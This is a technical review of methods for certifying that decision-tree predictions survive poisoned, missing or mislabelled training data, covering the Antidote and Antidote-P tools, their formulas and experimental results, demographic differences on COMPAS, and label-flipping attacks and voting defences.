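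Flipping a label changes a class's share of the points more than inserting a point does. If the class has share p of N points, one flip changes that share by 1/N, while one insertion changes it by p/(N + 1) or (1 − p)/(N + 1), depending on the inserted point's label. Meyer and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a flip to removing a point and inserting another with the opposite label.

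With two classes, an insertion or a removal reduces the majority's lead by at most one, but a flip can reduce it by two. Accepted applicants lead by three on the right side of "score ≤ 3". Once the learner has chosen this split, their majority survives any two insertions or any two removals, but two flips can reverse it and change the final label.

### Errors in one group

A user may suspect only some of the records, so each component has a targeted version that restricts the changes to records satisfying a condition g. The condition applies to records in T for FLIP and FAKE, and to the records to insert for MISS.

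In the hiring example, Meyer and colleagues suppose that the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. The condition g selects the Black applicants labelled "rejected", who are the two with scores of 1 and 8. FLIP₁ with this condition contains three datasets: the original and two copies, each with one of these applicants relabelled "accepted".

For targeted flips, the proportion rule counts only the eligible points. Let lᵢ be the smaller of l and the number of points with label i that satisfy g. At most lᵢ points can leave class i. The number that can join it is at most the smaller of l and the sum of the other classes' limits. Among the nine applicants, the share of accepted ones lies in [4/9, 5/9] instead of [3/9, 5/9], because no accepted applicant can be relabeled as rejected.

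For MISS, a condition on features alone does not narrow the interval. If all the missing records belong to women, for example, each could still have either label. A condition on the label does narrow it. If only accepted applicants can be missing, the accepted share cannot fall below its present value, so the interval under MISS₁ is [4/9, 5/10] instead of [4/10, 5/10].

The appendix formula for targeted FAKE contains an error that could make a proof unsound. When g allows removals from more than one class, the lower end for class i should be

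(c − kᵢ) / (N − kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of points with label i that could be removed, up to the budget k. Meyer and colleagues print N − k in the denominator. Suppose up to two records of Black applicants are fake, whatever their labels. Among the four rejected applicants with scores up to 3, only the one with a score of 1 is eligible, so kᵢ is 1. The printed formula gives a lower end of 3/2, which no share can reach. The corrected one gives 3/3.

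The hiring example also shows how much the choice of score intervals matters. Meyer and colleagues state that "score ≤ 3" is the only split that remains after selection under the targeted FLIP₁, and that the tool therefore certifies a Black applicant with a score of 7. In an independent calculation from their formulas, all eight splits remain, because the score interval for "score ≤ 3" is [0, 4] and none of the other seven splits has a lower bound above 3. One of them, "score ≤ 8", places the applicant among five rejected and three accepted applicants. A flip could turn this into a tie, so the analysis cannot prove a label.

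Retraining on the three datasets confirms that the prediction is robust. The learner chooses "score ≤ 3" every time, and the applicant is on the side with the accepted majority. Exact score ranges would be enough to prove this. They leave five splits, with thresholds at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and in each one the applicant's side keeps its accepted majority despite the flip. The published intervals would also be enough if the dataset had ten copies of every applicant and the budget stayed at one flip, because "score ≤ 3" would then be the only split left.

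### Filtering, sizes and scores

When the learner splits the data on a predicate φ, the analysis has to describe the part of each dataset that falls on the same side as the input. For FLIP and FAKE, it keeps only the records of T on that side and leaves the budget unchanged. This works for FLIP because predicates test features, not labels, so flipping a record's label doesn't move it to the other side.

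For MISS, the analysis also has to limit which points can enter a branch. Meyer and colleagues use the rule

MISSₘ with condition g, applied to T, becomes MISSₘ with condition "g and φ", applied to T↓φ.

To see why this is sound, let T′ be T together with a set S of at most m inserted points that satisfy g. The points of T′ that satisfy φ are those in T↓φ and S↓φ. S↓φ has at most m points, and each satisfies both g and φ. The same argument applies to the points that do not satisfy φ, with "not φ" in place of φ.

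The conditions accumulate along a path. After the tests "score > 3" and "score ≤ 6", an inserted applicant in that branch must have a score above 3 and at most 6. The analysis would still be sound without these conditions, but it would also cover impossible datasets, such as one with an applicant who scored 9 in the branch for scores up to 3.

Sometimes the accumulated conditions contradict each other. If the user suspects that only applicants with scores of at least 6 are missing, no inserted point can enter the left side of "score ≤ 3", so the class shares there cannot change. The published proportion rule for MISS does not check for such contradictions and still allows m insertions. A tool could set the budget to zero in these branches, which would narrow the intervals with little extra computation.

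The possible sizes of a part with N points also depend on the type of error. They are [N, N + m] for MISS, exactly N for FLIP, and [N − k, N] for FAKE. If all three are present, the range is [N − k, N + m]. Like Antidote, Antidote-P multiplies these sizes by interval impurities to get scores. For "score ≤ 3" and a budget of one, an independent calculation gives the following results.

| Error | Possible sizes, right side | Score interval | True range |
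|---|---|---|---|
| MISS₁ | [5, 6] | [1.11, 5.33] | [1.6, 3.2] |
| FLIP₁ | 5 | [0, 6] | [0, 3.1] |
| FAKE₁ | [4, 5] | [0, 2.5] | [0, 1.6] |

FLIP has the widest interval, even though its sizes are exact, because flips produce the widest ranges of class proportions. As with FAKE, each side gets the full budget.

The true range for MISS starts at 1.6, the score on the original data. Removing a point never raises a score based on Gini impurity, so inserting one never lowers it. A tool could therefore use the score on the original data as the lower end for MISS, without interval arithmetic.

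Insertions also affect when the learner stops. If all the points in a part have the same label, removing some of them under FAKE can't introduce a second label, but inserting one under MISS can. The left side of "score ≤ 3" contains only rejected applicants, so an ordinary learner would stop there. If an accepted applicant were inserted into that group, the learner would go on splitting, and the analysis of a deeper tree has to follow those splits too.

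### Combining errors

A user can list several components, such as up to ten missing records of women and up to five wrong labels anywhere. Meyer and colleagues apply them in a fixed order (MISS, then FLIP, then FAKE) and prove that this order covers every dataset any other order could produce.

Their proof goes through the other five orders in turn, but a shorter argument gives the same result. A record must be in the dataset before its label can be flipped, and it cannot change after it is removed. So whatever the order of the components, the changes to any single record come in the order insertion, flip, removal, though some of these steps may be missing. Doing all the insertions first, then all the flips and then all the removals therefore produces the same dataset.

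The other orders may cover less. Suppose MISS can insert only women with the label 1, and FLIP can change the label of any woman. If MISS comes first, the user can insert a woman with the label 1 and then flip her label to 0, which is impossible if FLIP comes first because her record has not been inserted yet. Without conditions, the order makes no difference, because MISS can insert the record with the label 0 directly and FAKE can remove a record without a prior flip.

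If a description contains several components of one type, the analysis merges them by adding their budgets and letting a record satisfy any of their conditions. Merging is sound but can be imprecise. For example, "up to two wrong labels among women and up to three among men" becomes "up to five wrong labels among women and men", which includes datasets with five flipped labels among the women.

For a combination of all three types, Meyer and colleagues bound the share of class i by

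lower end = (c − lᵢ − kᵢ) / (N − kᵢ + m),

upper end = (c + l′ᵢ + m) / (N − k′ᵢ + m),

and cap the results at 0 and 1. Here lᵢ and kᵢ limit how many points with label i can be flipped or removed, and l′ᵢ and k′ᵢ do the same for points with other labels. The lower end assumes that every inserted point belongs to another class, and the upper end that every inserted point belongs to class i.

With two classes, no conditions and enough points of each class, the lower end for the leading class and the upper end for the other have the same denominator. The leading class then passes the final test exactly when its lead exceeds

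m + k + 2l.

This is also the true condition for a safe label, so combining the errors does not by itself make the final test less precise.

Restricting which labels can be flipped can make the computed bounds imprecise. Meyer and colleagues give an example with seven points, two in class 0 and five in class 1. The attacker may have removed one point, which MISS₁ restores, and up to two labels may be wrong, but only for points that satisfy g. One of the two points in class 0 satisfies g. The appendix also counts the inserted point as one that could be flipped, so l₀ is 2 and the lower end for class 0 is (2 − 2)/(7 + 1) = 0. But inserting a point into class 0 and then flipping it gives the same result as inserting it into class 1. The true minimum is therefore 1/8, reached by inserting a point into class 1 and flipping the eligible point. The paper gives this minimum as 1/9 because it mistakenly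 counts two inserted points instead of one.

The version of the rule in the main text counts only the points already in T. It gives l₀ = 1 and a lower end of 1/8, which is exact in this case. It is also sound, because the formula already places the inserted points in the class where they lower the share most, so flipping them cannot lower it further.

Both versions lose precision when the same record could be either flipped or removed. Suppose that one Black applicant's rejection may be wrong and that one rejected Black applicant's record may be fake. The only eligible record on the left side of "score ≤ 3" has a score of 1. The formula subtracts this record twice, which gives a lower bound of (4 − 1 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3 for the rejected share. The true minimum is 3/4, because flipping the label makes the share 3/4 and removing the record makes it 3/3.

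### Thresholds that inserted points create

The soundness theorem for Antidote-P assumes that the learner chooses from a fixed set of predicates. This assumption suits features with a few known values, such as black-and-white pixels. But if a learner uses midpoints as thresholds, inserting a point between two values creates new thresholds. Meyer and colleagues do not discuss this case. The following counterexample and repair do not come from either paper.

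In this example, the training set contains ten copies of each of the nine applicants, 90 records in all, and a depth-one learner splits at midpoints. The best split is "score ≤ 4", halfway between 3 and 5, so an applicant with a score of 4 goes left, where all 40 records are rejections. When the published rules for MISS₁ are applied to the midpoints from these 90 records, the interval for this split's own score is [15.4, 19.7]. Every other split has a lower bound above 25, so only "score ≤ 4" remains. The rejected share on the left is at least 40/41, and the rules certify the rejection.

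Inserting one accepted applicant with a score of 4 gives the gap between 3 and 5 two midpoints, 3.5 and 4.5. The split with the lowest score is now "score ≤ 3.5", at 16.1. An applicant with a score of 4 goes right, where 41 of the 51 records are acceptances, so the learner predicts "accepted" instead of the label that the rules certified.

The theorem still holds, because "score ≤ 3.5" was not in the fixed set. But a robustness certificate for a midpoint learner could be wrong if the predicates were drawn from T. Antidote-P treats "score ≤ 3" and "score ≤ 4" as one predicate, but an inserted score of 4 separates the two, and Meyer and colleagues do not explain how the code handles this. FLIP does not have this problem, because flipping labels does not change feature values.

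The consequences are more drastic for a learner that keeps splitting until every leaf has a single label. Suppose no training record has the same features as the input x. If an attacker inserts a copy of x with the wrong label, the finished tree must fit that record and so gives x the wrong label. Any such x is therefore not robust to even one insertion. A depth limit or a truly fixed set of thresholds can prevent this, so a certificate for MISS depends heavily on how the learner chooses its thresholds.

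The symbolic predicates x ≤ [a, b) that Drews and colleagues introduced for removed points could repair the analysis. Thresholds in the same gap may divide the inserted points differently, but the intervals for MISS already allow up to m inserted points on each side, with any labels. The tool would need two more predicates per feature, for thresholds below the smallest value in T and above the largest, because an inserted point may lie outside the range of the data.

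Antidote's test for which predicates can split a dataset would also have to change. Under MISS, unlike FAKE, a predicate that does not split T may split it once a point is inserted. Any predicate that splits T also splits every dataset in MISSₘ(T), so Antidote can use all such predicates to set the cutoff for selection.

With this repair, the remaining split for the 90 records is "score ≤ [3, 5)". An applicant with a score of 4 could fall on either side, so the analysis correctly does not certify a label. An applicant with a score of 2 or 7 falls on the same side for every threshold in that range, and the analysis still certifies a label in both cases.

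Meyer and colleagues suggest other kinds of learner for future work. Antidote-P still appears to be the most recent tool that runs a decision-tree learner on sets of datasets, with no published successor found between 2022 and October 2026.

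## How much poisoning has been proved harmless

Both tools have certified predictions on real data, mostly for shallow trees and for poisoning of up to about 1% of the training set. They certified anywhere from none to all of the test inputs, depending on the data, the depth of the tree and the kind of error.

### Antidote on flowers, tumours and digits

Drews and colleagues ran Antidote on five datasets in 2020. Iris contains measurements of flowers from three species. Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer describe tumours as benign or malignant. The other two contain only the ones and sevens from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST-1-7-Real keeps the original grey levels, while MNIST-1-7-Binary reduces each pixel to black or white.

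| Dataset | Training points | Test inputs | Features | Accuracy at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 30 | 4 real | 20.0, 90.0, 90.0, 90.0 |
| Mammographic Masses | 664 | 166 | 5 real | 80.7, 83.1, 81.9, 80.7 |
| Breast Cancer | 456 | 113 | 30 real | 91.2, 92.0, 92.9, 94.7 |
| MNIST-1-7-Binary | 13,007 | 100 | 784 binary | 95.7, 97.4, 97.8, 98.3 |
| MNIST-1-7-Real | 13,007 | 100 | 784 real | 95.6, 97.6, 98.3, 98.7 |

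The accuracies matter because a learner that always returned the same label would be perfectly robust but useless. For the digits, Drews and colleagues measured accuracy on all 2,163 test images but, to save time, ran Antidote on only 100 of them, chosen at random.

For each dataset and depth, the experiments started with a budget of n = 1 and ran Antidote on every test input. They then kept doubling n, each time rerunning Antidote only on the inputs it had just certified. Dropping the others should lose no proofs, since the perturbed set for 2n contains the one for n. When every remaining input failed, a binary search between the last two budgets looked for a budget above the last successful one at which some input still passed. An input failed if neither Box nor Disjuncts could certify it, because the analysis was inconclusive, ran out of memory or took more than an hour.

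On MNIST-1-7-Real at depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 images for n = 64, about 0.5% of the training set. These proofs averaged about 800 seconds each. Given the sample size, the rate for all the test images could plausibly be from 29% to 48%. Researchers had long described decision-tree learners as unstable because small changes to the data can change the tests in the tree. The 38 proofs show that an input's label can still stay the same.

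The largest budget that Drews and colleagues highlight is n = 192, or about 1.5% of the data. Antidote proved in 90 seconds that one image would always be classified as a seven at this budget. Drews and colleagues do not give the tree's depth. The binary search would try 192 next if every input failed at 256, because 192 is halfway between 128 and 256.

Iris is unusual because a deeper tree was easier to certify. At depth 1, one of the two leaves holds equal numbers of two species, so removing a single flower can decide the label of every input that reaches it, and Antidote could prove little there. At depth 2, the learner can split that leaf, which makes the labels more stable.

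The tie probably also explains the 20% accuracy at depth 1. Iris has 50 flowers of each species. A tree that separates one species cleanly and always guesses the same one of the other two would classify at least half of the 30 test flowers correctly, whatever the split between training and test data. But if the evaluation counts a tie as an error, the tree gets only the test flowers of the separated species right, and six of those out of 30 would give exactly 20%.

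### Counting datasets or counting points

For n = 192 the perturbed set contains about 10⁴³² datasets, and for n = 64 it contains over 10¹⁷⁴. Drews and colleagues rightly use these figures to show that retraining on every dataset is infeasible. But the figures are a poor measure of how much poisoning a prediction can withstand, because they depend heavily on the size of the training set. A budget of 1% is six records in Mammographic Masses, which gives about 10¹⁴ datasets, and 130 images in the digit data, which gives more than 10³¹⁴.

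A larger number of possible datasets does not necessarily make the proof harder. Once the learner has chosen a split, checking that the majority class leads by more than n points takes one subtraction, however many ways there are to pick the n points. The number of datasets is an even worse guide when comparing kinds of error. A single missing record with real-valued features gives infinitely many possible datasets, while a single wrong label gives only |T| + 1, yet the wrong label can do more damage.

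The share of points poisoned is more informative than the absolute number. If a dataset doubles in size with the same class proportions, the majority class's lead and the number of points needed to reverse it both double. The absolute number still matters for judging a threat, because an attacker has to get that many records into the data, and one percent of Iris is a single record.

### Depth and real-valued features

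At depth 3 with a budget near 0.5%, Disjuncts took an average of 0.1 seconds per input on Iris, 0.2 on Mammographic Masses, 26 on Breast Cancer and 32 on MNIST-1-7-Binary. Breast Cancer took nearly as long as MNIST-1-7-Binary, although it has less than a twentieth of the training points.

The likely reason is the number of candidate splits. Breast Cancer has 30 features and 456 records, so one symbolic predicate for each gap between neighbouring values gives up to 30 × 455 = 13,650 candidates. MNIST-1-7-Binary has only 784, while MNIST-1-7-Real could have almost 200,000.

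On the greyscale images of MNIST-1-7-Real at depth 3, every Disjuncts run reached the one-hour limit, even at a budget of 0.05%, which is six or seven images. On the black-and-white version at the same depth, Disjuncts certified 52 of 100 images at a budget of 64. The greyscale runs never finished, so we can't tell from them whether those images' labels are robust. Antidote was a single-threaded prototype, so a faster implementation might have certified some of these images.

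More computing time would not help Box. In all the experiments, 95% of its runs finished within 20 seconds and the longest took 232 seconds, though Box attempted fewer of the hard cases because its inputs dropped out of the search earlier. On MNIST-1-7-Binary at depth 4, Box certified 15 inputs at a poisoning budget of 64 but only one of them at 128. Its runs on the other 14 still finished in 0.7 seconds on average, but without a proof.

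Shallow trees are much easier to certify, and they are nearly as accurate as deeper ones on all these datasets except Iris, which needs a second level. For Mammographic Masses, accuracy is the same at depth 1 as at depth 4. For Breast Cancer and the two digit datasets, the three extra levels add 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

### Missing records and wrong labels

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P in 2021 on Adult Income, COMPAS, Drug Consumption and the black-and-white digits. For each dataset they chose the smallest tree depth at which adding another level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. That depth was 2 for Adult Income (83% accuracy) and the digits (97%), and 1 for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%).

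The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P certified. MISS stands for missing records and FLIP for wrong labels. The columns give the budget as a share of the training set. In the targeted rows, the errors affect only Black people with a positive label in COMPAS, and only women with a negative label in Adult Income. A dash means the run needed more than 96 GB of memory.

| Error and dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
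|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISS, Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| MISS, COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| MISS, COMPAS targeted | 89.0 | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| MISS, Adult Income | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| MISS, Adult Income targeted | 98.8 | 97.2 | 86.6 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 31.6 |
| FLIP, Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
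| FLIP, COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| FLIP, COMPAS targeted | 89.0 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| FLIP, Adult Income | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| FLIP, Adult Income targeted | 98.6 | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.8 |

A budget of 1% is about 326 records in Adult Income, 46 in COMPAS and 13 in Drug Consumption. In Drug Consumption, 0.05% is less than one record, so the first column presumably allows for one record. Meyer and colleagues misquote two of their results in the text. The 98.8% they give for 0.05% missing records in Adult Income is the targeted rate. For COMPAS with 0.1% missing and 0.1% fake records, they give 50.5%, but their table has 52.9%.

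Wrong labels reduce certification rates more than the same number of missing records. But wherever the table allows the comparison, the rate for a given budget of wrong labels is at least as high as the rate for twice that budget of missing records. In Adult Income, for example, 70.2% of inputs are certified with a budget of 0.2% wrong labels, and 60.9% with a budget of 0.4% missing records.

On COMPAS, the rate is 52.9% when 0.1% of records may be missing and 0.1% may be fake, compared with 71.5% when 0.1% of labels may be wrong. Both budgets require the same lead in the final test, so the difference must come from the choice of split. On the other two datasets, the two budgets give almost identical rates.

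Targeting roughly doubles the budget the tool can handle. In COMPAS, 0.2% targeted flips give the same rate as 0.1% untargeted flips, and 0.4% targeted missing records give the same rate as 0.2% untargeted ones. Adult Income shows a similar pattern. Most of this gain probably comes from the condition on the label rather than the one on race or gender. If only positive labels can be wrong, corrections can lower the positive share but never raise it, so the interval for that share is half as wide.

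Many entries in the table repeat exactly, especially for the two datasets with depth-one trees. At that depth, certification depends only on which splits could still be selected and which side of each the input falls on, so whole groups of inputs lose their certificates together. In Drug Consumption, the share of inputs certified drops from 85.1% to 7.1% when the budget rises from about nine wrong labels to about 13.

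For the black-and-white digits at depth 2, Antidote-P certified 68% of inputs when 1% of training records were missing and 38% when 1% of training labels were wrong. At 0.1%, the rates were 100% and 95%.

### The price of a larger budget or a deeper tree

The blank entries for Adult Income fit the exponential growth in time and memory on that dataset. When the share of labels in doubt rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the time and memory needed to certify one input nearly tripled, from 1,800 seconds and 21 GB to 5,200 seconds and 60 GB. If memory use grew by the same factor again, it would reach about 170 GB at 0.7%, well over the limit. Even at 0.6%, certifying a thousand test inputs would take a single processor 60 days.

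Missing records take less time and memory to analyse than wrong labels. At 0.4% poisoning, an input took 77 seconds and 1.3 GB for missing records, compared with 810 seconds and 9.7 GB for wrong labels. Meyer and colleagues observe that settings with lower certification rates also need more time and memory. This is to be expected with Disjuncts, since each extra surviving split adds computation and another chance for the proof to fail.

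They also ran the two smaller datasets at depths 2 and 3, with wrong labels anywhere in the data.

| Wrong labels | COMPAS, depths 1, 2 and 3 (% certified) | Drug Consumption, depths 1, 2 and 3 (% certified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71.5, 51.5, 34.0 | 94.5, 83.8, 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 47.8, 27.7, 23.9 | 94.5, 55.9, 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 9.3, 2.5, 0.7 | 85.1, 27.5, 0.5 |
| 1.0% | 3.0, 0.7, 0 | 7.1, 0.8, 0 |

Meyer and colleagues attribute the decline to the full budget carrying over to each branch, which doubles its share of the data at every even split. This doubling cannot explain the whole decline. In Drug Consumption at a budget of 0.1% (one label), the certified rate falls from 83.8% to 8.5% between depths 2 and 3, yet at depth 1 even 0.7% wrong labels leave 85.1% of inputs certified. The third level must therefore also add many more possible splits or leaves with very narrow majorities.

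### How cleanly the classes separate

With up to 0.2% of training labels wrong, Antidote-P certified 94.5% of inputs in Drug Consumption, 70.2% in Adult Income and 47.8% in COMPAS. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how well the best first split separates the classes. They report that split's normalized (per-record) cost as 0.30 for Adult Income, 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.45 for COMPAS. With two classes, this cost cannot exceed 0.5, so the best COMPAS split leaves both sides badly mixed.

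Adult Income ranks first by the cost of its best split, but Drug Consumption has the highest certification rate. This is partly because the Adult Income tree has an extra level. At depth 2 and a budget of 0.2%, the rates are 70.2% for Adult Income, 55.9% for Drug Consumption and 27.7% for COMPAS, which matches the order of the costs. At 0.1%, however, Drug Consumption is ahead of Adult Income, at 83.8% to 72.9%. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule. The cost of the best split also doesn't measure its margin over the next-best split, and a wide margin makes the best split harder to displace.

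A high split cost directly affects the analysis, according to an independent calculation from the published formulas. Suppose there are two classes and up to l labels may be wrong. Interval arithmetic then widens the bounds on a split's cost by about 2l per side of the split, or 4l in total, in each direction. If 1% of the labels may be wrong, this is 0.04 per record. The best COMPAS split therefore has an upper bound of about 0.49, while even the worst possible split, with a cost of 0.5, has a lower bound of 0.48 or less. Because these ranges overlap, the analysis has to keep every test on every feature.

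An input then keeps its certificate only if all those tests put it on a side with the same safe majority. Just 3% of COMPAS inputs meet this condition.

The true range of the cost is much narrower than the computed intervals. If both sides of the best COMPAS split are equally mixed, a cost of 0.45 means that about 66% of the records on each side have the majority label. One flip then changes the cost by about 0.63, while the intervals allow a change of 4, about six times as much.

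In the same simplified model, 46 flipped labels could not change a leaf's label. A side of the split with half of the COMPAS records would have a majority lead of about 730, and the flips could reduce it by only 92. They could change the prediction only by making the learner choose another split, and the intervals greatly overstate how easily that happens.

### Differences between demographic groups

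In COMPAS, certification rates differ by race and gender. When any 0.4% of the labels could be wrong, Antidote-P certified 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people.

Meyer and colleagues explain this by looking at each group's training records separately. The same test gives the best split in every group, but its loss is 0.41 for White women and 0.46 for Black people. They conclude that predictions about Black people from trees trained on COMPAS are more likely to be vulnerable to errors in the data.

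The group costs do not fully explain the certification results, because the learner builds one tree from everyone's records. Whether Antidote-P certifies an input depends on that input's own feature values, not on how well a split works for other people of the same race. A rate of exactly zero could have a simpler cause. If the learner can split on race, and that split survives selection with no safe majority among Black people, no Black person can receive a certificate. Meyer and colleagues do not report which splits survived. Even if this was the cause, it would be unclear whether the learner could actually choose that split.

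The gap also depends on which labels the user suspects. Meyer and colleagues tried two assumptions about unequal policing:

- Black people may have wrongly received positive labels because they are over-policed. At 0.4%, about half of the inputs in every group are certified. From 1.1% to at least 10.8%, the rate is 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people.
- White people may have wrongly received negative labels because they are under-policed. The differences between the groups nearly disappear, and Black men have the highest rate.

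Both assumptions describe the same inequality but lead to very different results. Meyer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap under the over-policing assumption comes from the data or from the imprecision of the analysis.

In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) studied label errors in linear models, which are simpler than decision trees. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so its exact range can be calculated by finding the labels whose permitted changes shift the sum most. Even with exact ranges, they found that the definition of the possible errors affects which inputs are robust and whether demographic groups fare differently. They describe an exact solution for decision trees as currently impractical.

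In Adult Income the gaps are smaller. The certification rate for Black men is about five percentage points lower than for the other groups, and the rate for White women is lower by a similar amount at larger budgets. In Drug Consumption, men and women have similar rates. Meyer and colleagues do not compare racial groups there because over 91% of people in the dataset are White.

### Inputs that are neither certified nor broken

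To check whether the COMPAS gap was real, Meyer and colleagues looked for counterexamples, meaning datasets within the budget that change an input's predicted label. They took 100 test inputs, made 10,000 random sets of label changes at each budget, and retrained the tree on each set. The next table shows the results alongside the certification rates. The rate for the 3% budget is calculated from the undecided share they report.

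| Wrong labels | Certified (%) | Broken by random search (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.3 | 4 | 86.7 |
| 1.0% | 3.0 | 15 | 82.0 |
| 3.0% | 0 | 32 | 68.0 |

At 2%, the search broke 27 inputs.

A counterexample proves that the prediction for its input is not robust, since it is an actual dataset on which the learner returns another label. At a budget of 3%, the search found counterexamples for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the certification gap comes from the data. The results support their view that predictions for Black people are more fragile, but they are weak evidence of how much more, because only 100 inputs were split among the four groups and some groups must be small. The search also found its clearest differences at 3%, while the certification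 gap of 50.4% to zero was at 0.4%. The data and the imprecision of the analysis could both contribute to that gap.

Most inputs remain undecided because both methods are weak. Random flips are a poor attack, since many cancel out. If 139 labels (3% of the COMPAS dataset) are flipped at random, about 70 of them fall in a leaf that holds half of the records. If the majority share in that leaf is 66%, about 46 of these flips turn majority labels into minority labels and 24 do the opposite, so the majority's lead shrinks by only 44. An attacker who chose all 139 labels deliberately could reduce it by 278. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) have since built a label-flipping attack that exploits how trees are trained, but it aims to lower overall accuracy, not to change one chosen prediction.

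The certification rates may understate robustness, because the intervals include splits that the learner may never choose. At 0.5% poisoning, the true share of robust COMPAS inputs could therefore be anywhere between about 9% and 96%.

Researchers have nearly closed this gap for another kind of learner, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the training points closest to it. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) combines certification with a directed search. The tool first tries a quick proof. If that fails, it works out which properties any label-changing dataset must have and retrains only on datasets with those properties. The prediction is proved robust if none of these datasets changes the label, and is shown not to be robust if one does. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with a budget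 of 150 points, the tool decided every test case. An earlier method that could only certify had decided 36%.

A similar search seems feasible for depth-one trees, although neither Antidote nor Antidote-P attempts it. Suppose the ordinary learner chooses the split φ, and another split ψ would change the label of x. Comparing the splits' scores requires only each training record's label and its side of each split, so with two classes there are eight kinds of record. A budget of 23 flips, about 0.5% of COMPAS, can be divided among these kinds in fewer than eight million ways, so a program could check them all. If φ always scores better, the learner can't choose ψ and the analysis can discard it. If ψ sometimes scores better, the program has a specific dataset on which to retrain.

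## Attacks on tree learners and other kinds of guarantee

A poisoned training set that changes an input's predicted label also limits the budget that any sound tool could certify for that input. Let r(x) be the smallest number of changes to the training set that changes the predicted label of x. A certificate for a budget of n proves that r(x) > n, and a successful attack with m changes proves that r(x) ≤ m. If a tool certifies an input for 20 flipped training labels and an attacker changes its predicted label with 35, r(x) is between 21 and 35 inclusive. A more precise analysis or a better attack can narrow this range.

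For most COMPAS inputs the two limits are far apart, partly because random label changes are a weak attack. An attacker who knows how the learner chooses its splits can do much better.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Timber, the label-flipping attack by Calzavara and colleagues, assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. The simplest version of such an attack flips one label, retrains the tree, measures the accuracy, and restores the label before trying the next. After trying every record, it keeps the most damaging flip and starts another round. With 5,000 records and 500 flips, this can require training 2.5 million trees.

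Timber finds the same flips with less retraining. One flip rarely changes the split at the root, because that split depends on many records. Timber therefore works out, for each node, which label flips would leave its split unchanged. To test a flip, it follows the record down the tree to the first node whose split might change, and retrains the tree only from there down.

For any split, there are only four kinds of flip, because the flipped record has a positive or negative label and lies on the left or the right. Timber calculates the split's new score for each kind and compares it with the scores of other splits after the same flip. It uses entropy, another measure of how mixed the labels are, but the method also works with Gini impurity.

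Timber's test is exact for a single flip because it scores both splits on the same altered dataset, whereas Antidote-P computes a separate range for each split. But Timber's test can't certify robustness to more than one flip, since two flips that each leave the split unchanged on their own may change it together.

A faster variant tries the flips that need the least retraining first and ends each round at the first flip that reduces accuracy. On Musk2, with a budget of 10% of the training set, the simple attack did not finish within ten hours. Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes, and the faster variant took 29 minutes.

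Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of several trees. Their forests had 2 to 15 trees with depth limits from 2 to 25, and the attacker flipped 1% to 10% of the training labels, all from the positive class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and have a maximum of 1. The scores after the attack are presumably for 10% of labels flipped.

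| Dataset | No attack | Timber | Faster variant | Timber, labels cleaned | Timber, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The last two columns show the effect of defences. Label cleaning changes a record's label if enough of its nearest neighbours have a different one. Bagging trains many models on small samples and combines their predictions by vote. Both defences help, but the score returns to nearly its original value only on Breast-Cancer.

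These results are not directly comparable to the budgets that Antidote-P certified. The forests have more trees, and the trees are often deeper. Most of the budgets are also larger, and the attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy rather than change one prediction.

On the same learner and data, however, such an attack would limit how many inputs can be certified. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, the predicted labels of at least 20% of the test inputs have changed, so no sound tool could certify more than 80% of them at that budget. If a tool certifies 60% of the test inputs and their predicted labels are correct, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below 60%. Running Timber on Antidote-P's shallow trees would show how much room the certification rates have to improve.

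An attack on one chosen input would give a tighter limit, but Calzavara and colleagues note that few studies have examined such attacks on tree ensembles. Timber would need a different objective for this, because accuracy on a single input stays the same until its predicted label changes. The attacker would need to track something more gradual, such as the majority class's lead in the leaf that the input reaches.

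### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

Statisticians knew long before these attacks that a slightly different sample could produce a very different tree. Breiman's random forests, introduced in 2001, reduce this instability by combining many trees, each grown with some randomness. That research addressed ordinary variation between samples rather than attacks, but voting can also provide a guarantee against poisoning.

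*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A hash function assigns each record to a part using only that record's contents, so adding or deleting one record does not move any others and therefore changes at most one vote.

Suppose the winning class has vₐ votes and the runner-up has v_b. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The label therefore survives any n additions or deletions if

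2n < vₐ − v_b.

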